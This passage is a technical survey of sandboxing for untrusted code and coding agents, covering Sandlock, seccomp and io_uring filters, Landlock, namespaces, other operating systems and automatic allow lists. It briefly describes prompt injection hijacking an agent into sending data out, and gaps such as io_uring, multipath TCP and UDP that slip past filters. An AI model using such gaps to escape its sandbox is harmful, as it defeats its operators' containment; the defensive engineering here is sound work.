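| Whether it may connect to a particular host | When it calls connect | The supervisor |
| Whether the start of a new program calls for a stricter policy | When it calls execve | A function that the agent's developers supply and the supervisor runs |
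| Whether it may send a particular web request | When it sends the request | A local proxy |
| Whether to keep its changes to files | When it finishes | The supervisor, which has diverted the changes to a separate directory |

If Sandlock cannot make a decision without a race condition, it refuses the operation. The supervisor must also be ready before any untrusted code runs, so the new process applies its restrictions and then waits for a signal from its parent before starting the command.

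Sandlock handles connect by the copy-and-act method. Suppose the policy allows connections to one model provider. Sandlock looks up the provider's address once, at the start, so nobody can later redirect the name to another machine. When the command calls connect, the filter refers the call to the supervisor, which copies the destination from the command's memory and checks that the thread is still waiting. If the destination is allowed, the supervisor uses the pidfd_getfd system call to obtain its own descriptor for the command's socket, then connects the socket to the address it copied. Both descriptors refer to the same socket, so the command can use the connection as usual.

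Checking the address of an allowed host does little to control what the command sends there. An attacker might have an account with the host's provider and direct the agent to upload files to it. Sandlock can therefore route web traffic through its proxy and allow only certain methods and paths, such as reading from one part of a site. Most web traffic is encrypted, however, and the proxy can inspect it only if the command trusts a certificate that Sandlock supplies. Otherwise, Sandlock can restrict only which hosts the command contacts.

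The supervisor cannot perform execve on behalf of a command, because the call replaces the program in whichever process makes it. The original call therefore has to continue, and the kernel will read its arguments from memory again. To keep the arguments from changing before then, Sandlock first uses ptrace to stop every thread and process that could change this memory. It also tracks newly created processes so that none can start running unnoticed. It then reads the arguments, passes them to the developers' function and lets the call continue. Sandlock refuses the execve call on systems that restrict ptrace.

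The function can use the call as a sign that the work has entered a new stage. For example, installing packages with npm needs the network, but running the project's tests afterwards may not. When the function detects that the test program has started, it can withdraw network access for the rest of the run. Wang and Zheng do not rely on the call to recognise dangerous programs. An attacker can rename curl or write a replacement, so a rule that matches the name "curl" is useful mainly for logging.

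### Separate stages for data and network access

Sandlock can also give each program in a pipeline its own policy. In one example, the first program reads a private file and the second converts the text to capital letters. Only the first may read the directory that holds the file. An attacker who took over the second program would still receive the text through the pipe, but could not open any other file in that directory.

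The same arrangement can limit prompt injection, in which text from a web page or document gives an agent instructions that its user did not intend. The worst cases combine private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. A developer could run the program that reads untrusted text in a stage without network access, and keep private data away from the stage that has network access. If the untrusted text hijacks the first stage, the kernel still stops it from using the network.

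The stages still have to exchange data, and a hijacked stage can choose what it writes to the pipe. Sandlock does not check this content, and it cannot check whether the developer has divided the work sensibly. Many useful tasks also need all three ingredients in one stage.

### What supervision costs

Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on a six-core workstation with Linux 6.18 and compared it with Docker:

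| Test | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the echo command | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times as long as with Sandlock |
| Redis, a database: writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the rate without a sandbox |
| Small network message and its reply, median | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |
| The same, 99th percentile | 33 µs | 114 µs | Not reported |

The database test barely exercised the supervisor, because Redis ran under Sandlock's default fixed rules and the kernel handled nearly all of its work directly. In the message test, both ends ran in the sandbox and the supervisor carried out every send, which added about 35 microseconds to each round trip. This delay is negligible when an agent calls a language model over the network, since such a request takes between a tenth of a second and ten seconds, but it would be noticeable in programs that exchange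 thousands of small messages a second. If the policy restricts only TCP ports, Landlock enforces it without the supervisor.

All ten tests of Sandlock's restrictions, including reading a forbidden file, connecting to a forbidden host and creating too many processes, gave the expected result. These were fixed cases, with no attacker trying to win a race or confuse the supervisor, so they show that the rules work in ordinary use but not how well they resist attack. Wang and Zheng also ran Python, make, Node.js and pytest unmodified, but have not yet tested a wide range of development tools.

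Sandlock assumes that the kernel has no exploitable flaws. For hostile customers who share a machine, Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Sandlock's memory limit is also weaker than a container's. It counts the address space that a program requests through certain calls, so a program that reserves much more than it uses may hit the limit early, and memory that grows in other ways is not counted. Sandlock can discard a command's changes to files, but it cannot take back anything the command has sent over the network.

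### Operations in a shared queue

The filter can identify which operation a program requests when the arguments are pointers, but not when the request goes through io_uring, a Linux interface for programs that perform many input and output operations. Io_uring uses two queues in memory that the program and the kernel share, one for requests and one for results (Alden, 2026, *BPF comes to io_uring at last*).

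A program creates the queues by calling io_uring_setup. To open a file, it writes an entry to the request queue with a code for openat, the address of the path and the flags. It can add more entries to read the file or connect to a server, then submit them all with one call to io_uring_enter. The kernel carries out the operations and puts the results in the other queue. In one mode, a kernel thread watches the request queue, so the program can submit work without any system call.

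Seccomp runs when a program makes a system call, so for io_uring_enter it receives the descriptor of the queues and the number of new entries, but not the entries themselves. If the filter on the small client also allowed io_uring, an attacker could use the queue to open files and create AF_ALG sockets, even though the filter refuses openat and checks the family in every socket call.

In the 2020 discussion, one developer asked whether a filter that blocks openat should automatically block it in io_uring. The kernel does not do this, so anyone who depended on filtering had to forbid io_uring altogether. Docker removed io_uring's three system calls from its default allow list. In *docs*, a change proposed for Docker's documentation, dvdksn (2026) gives another reason: attackers could exploit flaws in io_uring to break out of containers. Programs that needed io_uring failed to start it. In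 GitHub's *io_uring is blocked by the default seccomp profile*, a Docker user reported the error "operation not permitted" and pointed out that the same profile allowed an older interface for asynchronous input and output.

### Filters for io_uring

The io_uring interface already had its own restrictions, but they applied to one pair of queues at a time. A program had to create the queues in a disabled state, list the permitted operations and then enable the queues. These restrictions did little to help a launcher confine an unmodified program, because the program creates its queues after the launcher has handed over control.

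As a remedy, Jens Axboe, who maintains io_uring, proposed in January 2026 to attach the list of operations to a thread or process instead, so that it would cover all queues created later (*Per-task io_uring opcode restrictions*, 2026). He soon added filters in classic BPF, the language that seccomp uses. Containers often forbid the more powerful extended BPF (Axboe, *io_uring cBPF filter support*, 2026). Linus Torvalds merged both features for Linux 7.0 in February (Linux kernel change log, *kernel/linux.git/io_uring/register.c, branch v7.0.11*, 2026).

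A seccomp filter covers all system calls, whereas each io_uring filter covers a single operation. In his review of an earlier draft, Christian Brauner objected that people would have to supply a filter for every operation, and asked for one that could cover them all. The merged version has no such general filter, but child processes inherit both the filters and the plain lists of permitted operations, which reduces the work. So does a flag named IO_URING_BPF_FILTER_DENY_REST, which refuses every operation that has no filter.

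The order of events makes these filters safe from the race in the timeline. The kernel first copies an operation's arguments into its own memory, then runs the filter on the copy, and then uses the same copy to carry out the operation. This is close to what Janus did with its buffer in the kernel. It also means that a filter can check some values that seccomp cannot reach. Besides the operation's code and general flags, it sees the following:

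| Operation | Values that the filter can check |
|---|---|
| socket | Address family, type and protocol |
| openat and openat2 | Flags for opening the file, the permissions for a new file and, for openat2, rules for following the path |
| connect, since Linux 7.2 | Address family and, for internet connections, the port and IP address |

liburing's manual page *io_uring_register_bpf_filter(3)* shows a filter that permits IPv4 sockets and refuses all others in only four instructions. They load the socket's address family, compare it with 2 (the value for IPv4), and return 1 to permit the operation or 0 to make it fail with the error EACCES ("permission denied").

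Filters still cannot read a file's path. With openat2, they can require a flag such as RESOLVE_IN_ROOT, which makes the kernel treat a chosen directory as the root of the file system and so keeps the path inside it, but they cannot check which directory the program chose. Rules about particular files therefore need Landlock or a similar mechanism.

The filter for connect arrived in June 2026, as recorded in the Linux kernel's *kernel/linux.git/io_uring/net.c, branch v7.2-rc7* (2026). Kar, who wrote it, made the kernel fill in the port and address only if the program has supplied an address long enough to contain them. Without this check, the filter might read data left over from an earlier operation. A filter can now restrict a program to one server if the program connects through io_uring, but restricting an ordinary connect call this way still requires a supervisor like Sandlock's.

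An operator who permits io_uring therefore has to write two policies and keep them consistent. If the seccomp filter blocks AF_ALG sockets, the io_uring filter for the socket operation must block them too. The launcher should install the io_uring rules before it starts the program, since they do not affect existing queues, and should make sure the program does not inherit a descriptor for an older, unrestricted queue. As with seccomp, the launcher needs the no_new_privs flag or an administrative privilege to install the rules, and a program can add restrictions but not remove them.

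An early version of the code broke this last guarantee. When the kernel rejected a new list of restrictions because the list contained an error, it also cleared the restrictions already in force. Axboe fixed the bug in April 2026, while Linux 7.0 was still in testing.

The syd sandbox was an early adopter. According to Arch Linux's *syd ring.1*, its launcher for io_uring programs permits five operations by default: read, readv, write, writev and epoll_ctl, which manages a list of descriptors to watch. A program can then use io_uring to read and write files it has already opened, but must open new ones through ordinary system calls, where the sandbox's other rules apply. Docker's documentation still listed all three io_uring calls as blocked by default when it was changed in March 2026, a month after the merge.

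## Rules on files, networks and other resources

Suppose a researcher wants to run a stranger's data-analysis script. The script may read /data/trials, which holds the dataset and the script itself, and write its results in /work/out, but it may not use the network. A seccomp filter can enforce the network rule by refusing every socket except those for communication on the same machine, as long as it also blocks io_uring and 32-bit calls. It cannot restrict the script to these two folders, because it cannot read paths. Several calls besides write change files: rename moves them, unlink deletes them and truncate can empty them. A filter that refused all the calls that change files would stop the script from saving its results.

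The kernel can apply a rule about a file or other resource only after it has found that resource, and Linux security modules apply their rules at this point. A program may request a file through openat, the older open call or io_uring, but every request reaches the same kernel code for opening files, which calls the module. Administrators have long used SELinux and AppArmor to write such rules for whole systems, and Landlock lets an unprivileged process write them for itself.

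### Landlock, step by step

Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, the kernel's guide to the mechanism, describes a sequence built on three system calls. For the script, it would look roughly like this:

```
1  landlock_create_ruleset   handle: all file rights, TCP and UDP ports
2  landlock_add_rule         beneath /usr:          read, list, execute
3  landlock_add_rule         beneath /data/trials:  read, list
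4  landlock_add_rule         beneath /work/out:     read, list, write,

truncate, create, delete
5  prctl                     set no_new_privs
6  landlock_restrict_self    apply the ruleset to this thread
```

Line 1 lists the kinds of action that the ruleset handles. Landlock denies these by default and, with one exception, ignores any action not on the list. A developer who forgets to list truncation therefore leaves it unrestricted. Because the list is explicit, a kernel update cannot make an old program's sandbox stricter and break the program.

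Lines 2 to 4 grant exceptions. The launcher opens each directory and passes its descriptor to the kernel, so the rule applies to the directory itself rather than to its path. Python and its libraries are in /usr. A real policy would need a few more entries, such as those for time-zone data and /dev/null. No rule grants access to a port, so all the TCP and UDP actions from line 1 remain forbidden.

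After line 6, the kernel checks each request to open a file by looking for a rule on the file and then on each of its parent directories. If the script opens /work/out/results.csv for writing, the kernel finds the rule on /work/out and allows it. If the script opens the user's private key, the kernel reaches the root directory without finding a rule, and the call fails with "permission denied". Changing the path in memory or moving a directory during the call, as in Garfinkel's attacks on Janus, does not bypass the rules, because the kernel checks the file it has actually reached.

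A rule on a file or any directory above it is enough to grant access, so a rule lower down cannot remove access granted higher up. If the researcher made all of /work writable, a second rule could not make /work/archive read-only. Salaün therefore recommends granting rights as far down the directory tree as possible.

As with seccomp, new threads and child processes inherit the restrictions, which also remain in force after execve. A process can add up to 16 layers of rules but cannot remove any. An action is allowed only if every layer and the ordinary file permissions permit it.

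Landlock also has to block some indirect ways around its rules. The script could try to move a file from the read-only dataset into /work/out and edit it there. Landlock blocks any move or link that would increase the script's access to a file. It also blocks all moves between directories unless a rule grants the right to make them, which is the exception to the list in line 1. The script could also use ptrace to take over the researcher's text editor, which is unrestricted. Landlock prevents this by letting a confined process trace only processes that are under at least the same restrictions.

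Files that are already open when line 6 runs stay usable. A program can therefore open what it needs and then confine itself, but a launcher has to close everything the script should not be able to use.

### What later versions added

Landlock started with files and has gained other resources one at a time. A program can ask the kernel which version it supports.

| Landlock version | Linux release | Addition |
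|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | Rights on files and directories |
| 2 | 5.19 | Controlled moves and links between directories |
| 3 | 6.2 | Truncating files |
| 4 | 6.7 | TCP ports, for listening and connecting |
| 5 | 6.10 | Commands to devices through ioctl |
| 6 | 6.12 | Signals, and abstract UNIX sockets, which have a name but no file |
| 8 | 7.0 | Applying a ruleset to all threads of a process at once |
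| 9 | 7.1 | UNIX sockets that have a path in the file system |
| 10 | 7.2 | UDP ports |
| 12 | 7.4, still in testing | Namespaces and capabilities, the separate parts of the administrator's power |

Versions 7 and 11 changed logging and the way a program sets no_new_privs.

Some early gaps in Landlock were serious. Before version 3, a process with read-only access to a dataset could still empty the dataset's files if the user's permissions allowed it. When Landlock added TCP rules, Phoronix's *Landlock Access Controls Extended To Networking With Linux 6.7* mentioned complications with UDP. More than two years later, Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.2-rc1*, submitted UDP support. Until then, a process denied TCP access could still send data out in UDP packets, for example disguised as DNS queries.

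Salaün advises developers to use whatever protections the running kernel supports and do without the rest. That makes sense for a program such as a PDF reader that confines itself in case of a bug, since some protection is better than none. It is risky for a launcher of untrusted code, because on an old kernel the rule against network access would silently go unenforced. Wang and Zheng were stricter with Sandlock, which will not start on any kernel that lacks Landlock version 6.

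### What Landlock leaves open

The last finished release is Linux 7.3, and 7.4 had reached its fifth test version by the end of November (González, 2026, *Linus Torvalds lanza Linux 7.4-rc5 con una avalancha de correcciones*). Even the version of Landlock now in testing has no rights that correspond to several actions on files. A confined process can call stat to learn whether a file exists, how large it is and when it last changed, and it can call chmod on any file that its user owns. The script could therefore make the researcher's private key readable to every other account on the machine, even though it could not read the key itself.

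The network rules restrict port numbers but not addresses, so a process that may connect to port 443 can connect to that port at any address. The TCP rules also don't cover multipath TCP, a variant that can use several network links at once and falls back to ordinary TCP when the server doesn't support it. The script could therefore use a multipath socket to reach an ordinary server despite the ban on TCP. A seccomp filter can block multipath sockets because the protocol number is in a register, which the filter can read.

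Landlock can allow or refuse ioctl calls on a device file, but it cannot filter them by command, apart from a few generic commands that it always allows. A process that needs the GPU therefore gets access to all of the driver's commands. Landlock does not limit memory or processor time. On OverlayFS, the layered file system that many containers use, a rule on one layer has no effect on the merged directory tree that programs see.

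### Hiding instead of refusing

Namespaces take a different approach. Bubblewrap, a small launcher that the desktop application system Flatpak uses, builds a separate view of the machine and starts the program inside it. For the script, the command might be:

```
bwrap --unshare-all --proc /proc --dev /dev \
      --ro-bind /usr /usr --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
      --ro-bind /data/trials /data/trials \
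      --bind /work/out /work/out \
      confine python3 /data/trials/analyse.py
```

The first option creates new namespaces, including those for processes, mounts and the network. Bubblewrap then sets up an empty root directory and bind-mounts the three directories into it, two of them read-only. A bind mount makes an existing directory appear in a second place. The last line starts a helper program, `confine`, which adds further restrictions before starting Python.

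If the script now tries to open the private key, it gets "no such file or directory", because no path visible to it leads to the key. The stat and chmod calls fail for the same reason. Many programs handle a missing file better than a permission error, since they often look for optional settings files and continue without them. However, a program may write a file to a directory in the temporary root and report success, even though the file will be lost when the sandbox ends.

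The new network namespace contains only a loopback interface, which the processes inside can use to communicate with one another. The script can still create an internet socket, but a connection to any outside server fails because the network is unreachable. This applies to every internet protocol, including multipath TCP. Because the namespace blocks all outside servers, the launcher has to provide a proxy to permit a single one. Abstract UNIX sockets belong to a network namespace, so the script cannot reach those outside its own. A UNIX socket with a path stays reachable if its file is visible. If the researcher also mounted /run, the script might find a container manager's control socket there and use it to start an unconfined program.

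Wang and Zheng put the startup time of launchers like bubblewrap at about 30 milliseconds, roughly a tenth of Docker's. A stronger objection to bubblewrap than speed is that it can expose more of the kernel to attack. An ordinary user can set up the other namespaces only by first creating a user namespace, which gives the process all capabilities inside it. These capabilities let the process reach kernel code for mounting file systems and configuring firewalls that normally only an administrator can use. Salaün notes that namespaces were never designed for access control and that their complexity can cause security problems, especially when untrusted processes can manipulate them. A launcher should therefore create the namespaces it needs and then stop the workload from creating more. Version 12 of Landlock adds a rule that can restrict namespace creation.

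Hiding files also depends on the mount code being correct. In October 2026, kernel developers fixed several race conditions that could expose files hidden beneath a mount, according to Kernel Dispatch's *Linux kernel* (2026).

### Other operating systems

On macOS, the kernel's sandbox, known as Seatbelt, applies a profile written in a small Lisp-like language. A profile for the script could start with `(deny default)` and add `(allow file-write* (subpath "/work/out"))`. The same profile can also cover network connections and requests to other system services, which require several separate mechanisms on Linux. Child processes inherit the profile. The kernel compares rules with a file's real path, so a rule for /tmp, which is a link to /private/tmp, doesn't match. Apple has deprecated sandbox-exec, the command that applies a profile to an arbitrary program, and has published little about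 the profile language, so people who write profiles rely on Apple's own examples and on trial and error.

OpenBSD programs can restrict themselves with two system calls, pledge and unveil. With pledge, a program limits itself to certain groups of operations, called promises, such as "stdio" for basic input and output or "rpath" for reading files. If it attempts an operation outside those groups, the kernel normally kills it. With unveil, the program names the paths it needs, and the kernel hides the rest of the file system. Pledge's groups are much easier to use than a list of system calls, because OpenBSD's developers maintain the kernel and the C library together and can adjust the groups when either changes. By default, pledge restrictions end when the process executes another program, so pledge works better for developers confining their own software than for launchers confining other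 people's.

Once a process enters capability mode in FreeBSD's Capsicum, it cannot open an absolute path or connect to an address of its choice. It can use only the descriptors it holds, each with its own list of permitted operations, and can open files beneath a directory for which it has a descriptor. Most programs need outside help with tasks such as looking up a domain name, and the Casper library provides this help through separate processes. Wang and Hsu (2026), in *Enhancing the Casper Library Security with Mandatory Access Control*, point out that these helper processes run with normal privileges, so an attacker who takes one over escapes the restrictions. They confined the helpers with a kernel module that allows each one only a few files and operations. In their test, a simulated attacker inside the helper for user groups could not start programs, read other files or open connections.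 Most functions slowed by at most 6%. They did not test an attack on the domain-name helper, which is harder to confine because it needs the network.

Windows attaches restrictions to the access token, a record of the user's identity, groups and privileges that the kernel checks when a process opens an object. A launcher can create a restricted token that lacks some of the privileges. It can also add identities to the token, and the process can then open an object only if a second check against those identities also succeeds. AppContainer, introduced in Windows 8, gives an application its own identity. The application can then open only objects whose access lists allow that identity or a broader class of applications, and it needs a declared capability to use the internet. To let the script write its results, the researcher would add the container's identity to the output folder's access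 list. Neither mechanism filters system calls, but a separate setting can block calls to the kernel's window and graphics code, which has often had flaws.

### One policy through all the layers

On Linux, the launcher has to apply the layers in a particular order. It first closes every descriptor the script should not inherit. Bubblewrap then sets up the namespaces. Landlock comes next because a process under its file rules can no longer mount anything. The seccomp filter comes last because it forbids calls that the earlier steps need. In the command above, confine applies Landlock and the filter, then starts Python.

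| Part of the policy | Main mechanism | If that layer is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read the dataset without changing it | Landlock, which grants no write access there | Only the read-only mount protects the data. Without that too, the script can overwrite or delete it |
| Write only in /work/out | Landlock | Only the mounts keep the script away from other files, so a flaw in the mount code may expose them |
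| Learn nothing about other files | Mount namespace | Landlock still prevents opening them, but the script can look up their sizes and dates and change their permissions |
| Use no network | Network namespace | The filter can still refuse internet sockets. Landlock's port rules alone would leave multipath TCP open |
| Inherit nothing from the launcher | Closed descriptors | The script can send data through a connection that the launcher left open, whatever the other layers forbid |
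| Reach little of the kernel | Seccomp filter | The script can attack rarely used kernel code, and a successful exploit can switch off every other layer |

The overlap is deliberate, because each of these mechanisms has had bugs and two layers seldom fail in the same way at the same time. Sakkinen, a Linux kernel developer, recommends a similar combination for coding agents. Detailed file rules form the inner layer and protect the user's home directory. The outer layer is a container, preferably running on gVisor, with a disposable file system so that damage to the system doesn't matter.

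Even with every layer in place, the script can copy the whole dataset into /work/out. If a backup program uploads that folder, the data leaves the machine without the script using the network. The script could also leave a Python file there that the researcher later runs outside the sandbox. The policy allows both writes because it controls where the script can write, not what it writes. The researcher can reduce the risk by treating the folder's contents as untrusted.

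### Whether object rules make the filter unnecessary

In the table, Landlock and the namespaces enforce every part of the policy that the researcher stated. The filter adds something the researcher didn't ask for, and it is the hardest layer to maintain. An update to the C library may start using a new system call and break the program, and the operator may need to rewrite each rule for io_uring. A rule such as "read beneath /data/trials" stays correct whichever calls the program uses. Landlock is also taking over work that only filters used to do. For example, Docker's filter has to reject every clone3 call, but Landlock's new namespace rule works for both clone3 and the older calls. On this view, operators should put their effort into object rules and drop the filter.

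However, an object rule only controls whether a process may use a given object. It leaves the rest of the system-call interface open, along with any flaws in the code behind it. Landlock has no rule for the AF_ALG sockets used in the Copy Fail attack, and the network namespace does not remove them, but a system-call filter can block them. Many flaws also appear to be undiscovered. Torvalds (2026), in *Linux 7.4-rc2*, wrote in November that AI had driven many of the fixes in an unusually big test version. One maintainer had said that fixes to the kernel's BPF code were arriving faster than new reports, but Torvalds thought most other areas had not reached that point.

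Landlock is itself kernel code. It had 1,933 lines before Linux 7.0 (Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.0-rc1*) and 2,571 by the count in Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1*. That is tiny by the kernel's standards, but in September developers had to fix a bug that made Landlock use memory after releasing it (Kernel Dispatch, *Linux kernel updates*, 2026).

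The reply is convincing where somebody might attack the kernel, but it does not justify a long filter in every case. Wang and Zheng keep Sandlock's filter short by mainly blocking calls that Landlock cannot control. This is reasonable for a developer whose main worry is that an agent will delete files or leak a key. When strangers share a machine, an allow list puts far more kernel code out of reach, but the operator must first find out which calls each program needs.

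## Working out which calls a program needs

An allow list has to cover every call a program will make, including calls in library code its developers have never read. An operator can run the program and record its calls, or analyse its machine code without running it. Recording tends to miss calls the program rarely makes, while analysis tends to include calls it never makes.

### Two wrong lists for one small program

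In *Playing in the Sandbox*, Alhindi and Hallett (2025) asked developers to sandbox a 115-line watchdog program written in C. About every two seconds, the program checks whether a port on a remote server is open and adds a line to a log. Once the log exceeds 200 bytes, the program renames the file and starts a new one. In normal operation, this loop needs nine system calls: openat, write, close, lseek, newfstatat (which reports the log's size), socket, connect, clock_nanosleep (which waits) and rename.

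The usual recording tool is strace, which prints each system call as a program makes it. If an operator runs the watchdog under strace for ten seconds and copies the calls into a filter, the filter will lack rename. The watchdog calls rename only once its log exceeds 200 bytes. Each log line takes 28 bytes if the port is open, so a new log first passes that limit at the eighth check, after about 16 seconds. If the filter kills the process when it makes a forbidden call, the watchdog dies at that point. If the filter returns an error instead, the failure is harder to notice, because the code never checks whether rename succeeded. The log keeps growing, and at every check the watchdog records a rotation that did not happen.

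A static analyser disassembles the program and its libraries, traces which functions call which, and lists every system call reachable from the starting point. It finds rename without the log having to fill up. Calls through pointers are harder to analyse, because the target may depend on data that exists only at run time. Suppose the watchdog's developer adds a table of maintenance functions, and the loop chooses one according to a configuration file. One of these functions restarts the program with execve for debugging. The analyser cannot determine which function a production server will choose, so it has to include the system calls made by all of them, including execve.

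| Call | Does the loop need it in production? | In the ten-second trace? | On the static list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| openat, write, connect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| rename | Yes | No | Yes |
| mmap, which maps memory | No | Yes, from loading the libraries | Yes, because memory allocation can use it |
| execve | No | Yes, from launching the watchdog | Yes, because of the restart function |

The trace misses rename, which the program needs, and includes unneeded calls from the program's launch, which strace also records. The operator can exclude the launch calls by starting the trace later, but can find rename only by running longer or better tests.

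If the allowlist omits a call the program needs, the program will break sooner or later, and somebody will probably notice. Permitting an unneeded call has no visible effect until an attacker uses it, for example by hijacking the watchdog and calling execve to start a shell. Operators therefore have a strong incentive to permit too many calls.

### Seven developers and seven filters

Alhindi and Hallett recruited seven developers who had used seccomp before. One had built container software, another taught seccomp at a university, and a third had written exploits for badly sandboxed programs. Each received about $250 for 90 minutes. They had an hour to confine the watchdog, using any documentation or tools they liked, then filled in a standard usability questionnaire and sketched their ideal sandbox.

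Six of the seven developers produced a working filter. All six filters were allow lists of 9 to 27 calls, and no two were the same. Two developers copied every call strace printed, which allowed 15 unneeded calls, including the one that starts other programs. Two left out exit_group, which the watchdog needs to stop cleanly after an error. The seventh developer copied a filter written in raw BPF and spent the session trying to understand it.

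One developer gave the strace output to ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first filter allowed every call by default, but the developer noticed and corrected this. The watchdog still broke after a few rounds because the trace had not included the `rename` call, and the developer found the cause only after a hint from the researchers. This developer took the longest of the six who succeeded.

Only one participant checked system-call arguments, limiting each write to 32 bytes and reasoning that buffer-overflow attacks usually need longer writes. The longest line in the watchdog's port log is 30 bytes, but a five-digit port number would make it 33 bytes, and the filter would block it. Others avoided such rules because any change to the program might break the rules. Nobody rewrote the watchdog to open its files before installing the filter, although this would have allowed a stricter filter.

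Several developers found it hard to match the calls in the trace to the source code. Two did not recognise rename, and two had to find out that lseek came from opening a log in append mode. One filter killed the watchdog over restart_syscall, a call the kernel uses to resume an interrupted wait, and the developer could not reproduce the failure. When asked for an ideal design, some wanted broad permissions such as "file access", much like OpenBSD's pledge, and one wanted automatic help, unaware that tools for this already existed.

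Seven people are too few to show how common each mistake is, and they had only an hour. But they were experienced users working with a very simple program, and a machine-learning framework has far more code and many more rarely executed code paths.

### Automatic lists

*SysComb* (Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues, 2026) describes three of the tools published around 2020 for working out which system calls a program needs. Sysfilter (2020) uses only static analysis and permits every call it finds reachable in a program and its libraries. Confine (2020) runs a container to see which programs start inside it, then analyses each one statically, so it can miss a program that did not start during the run. Chestnut (2021) starts with a list from static analysis and refines it with test runs, so the refinement depends on how well those runs cover the program.

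*SysPart* (Rajagopalan, Kleftogiorgos and colleagues, 2023) measured sysfilter on six servers, but did not measure the other two tools. Sysfilter allowed between 98 and 119 calls per server, about a quarter of the 451 that Linux 6.3.1 offered. The paper also checked the filters against 535 samples of shellcode, the machine code that an exploit runs after taking over a process. If an attacker could replace a blocked call with an equivalent one, the filters stopped only 13% to 37% of the samples, depending on the server.

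One reason is that each of these tools produces a single list of allowed calls for a program's whole life. If a server needs a dangerous call only at startup, the call stays available while it handles requests from strangers.

### Filters for start-up and for serving

A phase-specific filter changes as the program moves from one stage to the next. The web server Nginx, for example, first reads its configuration, opens its listening sockets and starts worker processes. Each worker then enters a loop that answers requests until the server shuts down. Nginx needs clone to create the workers, but the workers don't need it afterward. A second filter, installed just before the loop, can forbid clone and so block an attack that needs the call to exploit a kernel flaw from 2013. TSP, an early tool for phase-specific filtering, needed the server's source code and a person to mark where serving begins.

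SysPart works on compiled binaries and finds where to install the filter largely by itself. It locates all the loops in the machine code, runs the server, and measures how long each thread spends in each outermost loop. The loop that takes the most time is the thread's main loop. For the six servers, starting them and letting them wait for requests was enough, since they wait inside the main loop. SysPart then finds all the system calls reachable from that loop and rewrites the binary to install a filter just before the loop.

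Most of SysPart's analysis narrows down which functions a program can call through pointers. For example, it traces the pointer used by Nginx's sorting function back to the two places that supply it, which shows that only two functions can be called through it. In other cases, it compares the number of arguments the caller prepares with the number each function expects. SysPart also searches for libraries that a server loads while running. The web server Apache, for instance, needs 14 more system calls if it loads its encryption module.

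The lists became only slightly shorter. SysPart's serving filters allowed 85 to 104 calls, compared with 92 to 112 for the whole program from its main function onwards, and Apache's list did not shrink. These counts exclude libraries loaded at run time. Removing even a few calls can matter a lot, though. The filters stopped 30% to 77% of the shellcode samples, again counting equivalent calls.

SysPart could not make the lists tighter because of calls such as execve. Nginx uses execve to upgrade itself and Redis uses it to restart in debug mode, both outside the main loop. Both programs reach it through functions whose addresses appear in their data. SysPart could not rule out that the loop calls one of these functions through a pointer, so it kept execve on both lists.

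Static analysis can also miss calls because of bugs or because it stops too early. Rajagopalan and colleagues found seven problems in TSP that made it omit calls a server needed. For example, TSP did not analyze the code that the name server Bind runs after its serving loop ends. That code calls epoll_ctl during clean-up, so TSP's filter killed Bind at that point. Static analysis also cannot cover machine code that a program generates while running.

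### The proposal for filters with a memory

A process can add seccomp filters but not remove them, so an early filter has to permit everything that a later phase needs. In *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF*, Jia, Zhu and colleagues (2023) found that Nginx needs 52 calls during start-up and 93 while serving, and that 36 calls appear in both groups. The first filter must therefore allow 109 calls, about twice as many as start-up needs. When serving begins, the second filter removes just the 16 calls needed only during start-up.

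A container launcher that needs administrator rights to install a seccomp filter must install it before giving up those rights, and then start the container's program with execve. The filter therefore has to allow execve. Ideally it would allow the call only once, but the filter keeps no data between calls, so execve stays available for as long as the container runs.

Jia and colleagues proposed writing seccomp filters in extended BPF, which can store data. One filter could then record the current phase and allow only that phase's calls. Across six servers, this would have cut the start-up list by 34% to 55%. The filter could also limit how often a process makes a call, delay one call until another has finished, or copy an argument out of the process's memory and check the copy without a race.

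Zhu (2021) had already sent kernel developers an earlier version in *eBPF seccomp filters*, and they objected to giving such filters to ordinary users. Lutomirski (2021) did not object to the language itself but doubted that filters should keep state, and doubted even more that they should read a process's memory. Lutomirski argued that seccomp was simple enough for people to understand its implementation and that it worked without special privileges. Extended BPF had no adequate permission model for unprivileged users.

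Cook (2021) called this lack "the blocker" and also objected that the BPF code had needed far too many apparent security fixes for something that sandboxes depend on. A search of the kernel's history found 12 to 18 fixes a year from 2017 to 2020 for what looked like security flaws in that code. A filter could block the bpf call to keep a confined process away from the code, but then a container launcher running under the filter could not install such filters for its own containers.

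The 2023 design addressed some of these problems by giving filters a way to store data for each process without exposing the kernel's internal records, and by letting administrators reserve the feature for privileged processes. It did not change BPF's record of flaws. According to Rossi and colleagues, the proposal never had enough support from kernel developers to be merged.

### SysComb: changing the filter from outside

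SysComb provides stateful filters without using seccomp. A privileged program, the tracer, loads extended BPF code into an unmodified kernel (version 6.6 or later), where the code monitors an unmodified application. This design depends on extended BPF, a dependence Cook refused, but only an administrator can load the code, so the question of what ordinary users may do with it does not arise.

The developer names the places in the program where its state changes, such as the function where Nginx begins serving. SysComb puts a user probe at each one. When a thread reaches the probe, the kernel runs a small BPF program that updates the thread's entry in a table of current states. In tracing mode, SysComb records the calls each thread makes in each state and the transitions between states. In enforcement mode, the kernel looks up the thread's state at every system call and checks the call against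 that state's list of calls.

To block a call, SysComb has to attach its code to the roughly 1,000 kernel functions that carry out system calls, because the kernel has no single point where it could block them all. If the policy is to kill the thread, SysComb also makes the call fail, because a kill signal does not take effect immediately and the kernel might otherwise carry out part of the forbidden call.

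Developers can choose between two strategies. Under the least-privilege strategy, each state gets only the calls recorded in it, so a thread may gain calls when it moves to a new state. The seccomp-like strategy follows seccomp's rule that a thread can only lose permissions, which means that each state must also allow everything that later states need. SysComb works this out by passing permissions backward through the graph of states. For example, suppose a server starts up, alternates between listening and serving, and finally moves from listening to clean-up:

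| State | Calls recorded in this state | Calls allowed under the seccomp-like strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | openat, bind, listen | openat, bind, listen, accept, read, write, unlink |
| Listen | accept | accept, read, write, unlink |
| Serve | read, write | accept, read, write, unlink |
| Clean-up | unlink | unlink |

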